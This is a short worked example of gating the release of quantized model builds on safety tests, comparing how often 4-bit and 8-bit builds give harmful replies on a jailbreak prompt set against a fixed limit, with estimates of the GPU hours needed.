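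The four sets of safety prompts require 23,400 replies from the three models. In the audit for *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, 48,603 replies from models of up to 7.6 billion weights took about 35 GPU hours, so 23,400 would take around 17 GPU hours, not counting the judge.

Suppose the 4-bit build passes everything except the jailbreak test. The original gives at least one harmful reply on 310 of the 1,000 prompts and the build on 352, with 121 prompts changing to harmful and 79 changing from harmful. The shift is +4.2 points, with a 90% interval from +1.9 to +6.5, so the build could exceed the limit of 5 and the company doesn't release it. On the same prompts, the 8-bit build gives a harmful reply on 314, with 77 changes one way and 73 the other. Its interval runs from −1.6 to +2.4 points, which is within the limit. (If the 8-bit build had shifted as well, the company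 would have had to look for a fault in the test, such as a different chat format.)

The company can release the 8-bit build if it passes the other tests and fits on users' laptops. If not, the company can try another 4-bit format or repair the build, then repeat the tests on prompts it has held back.
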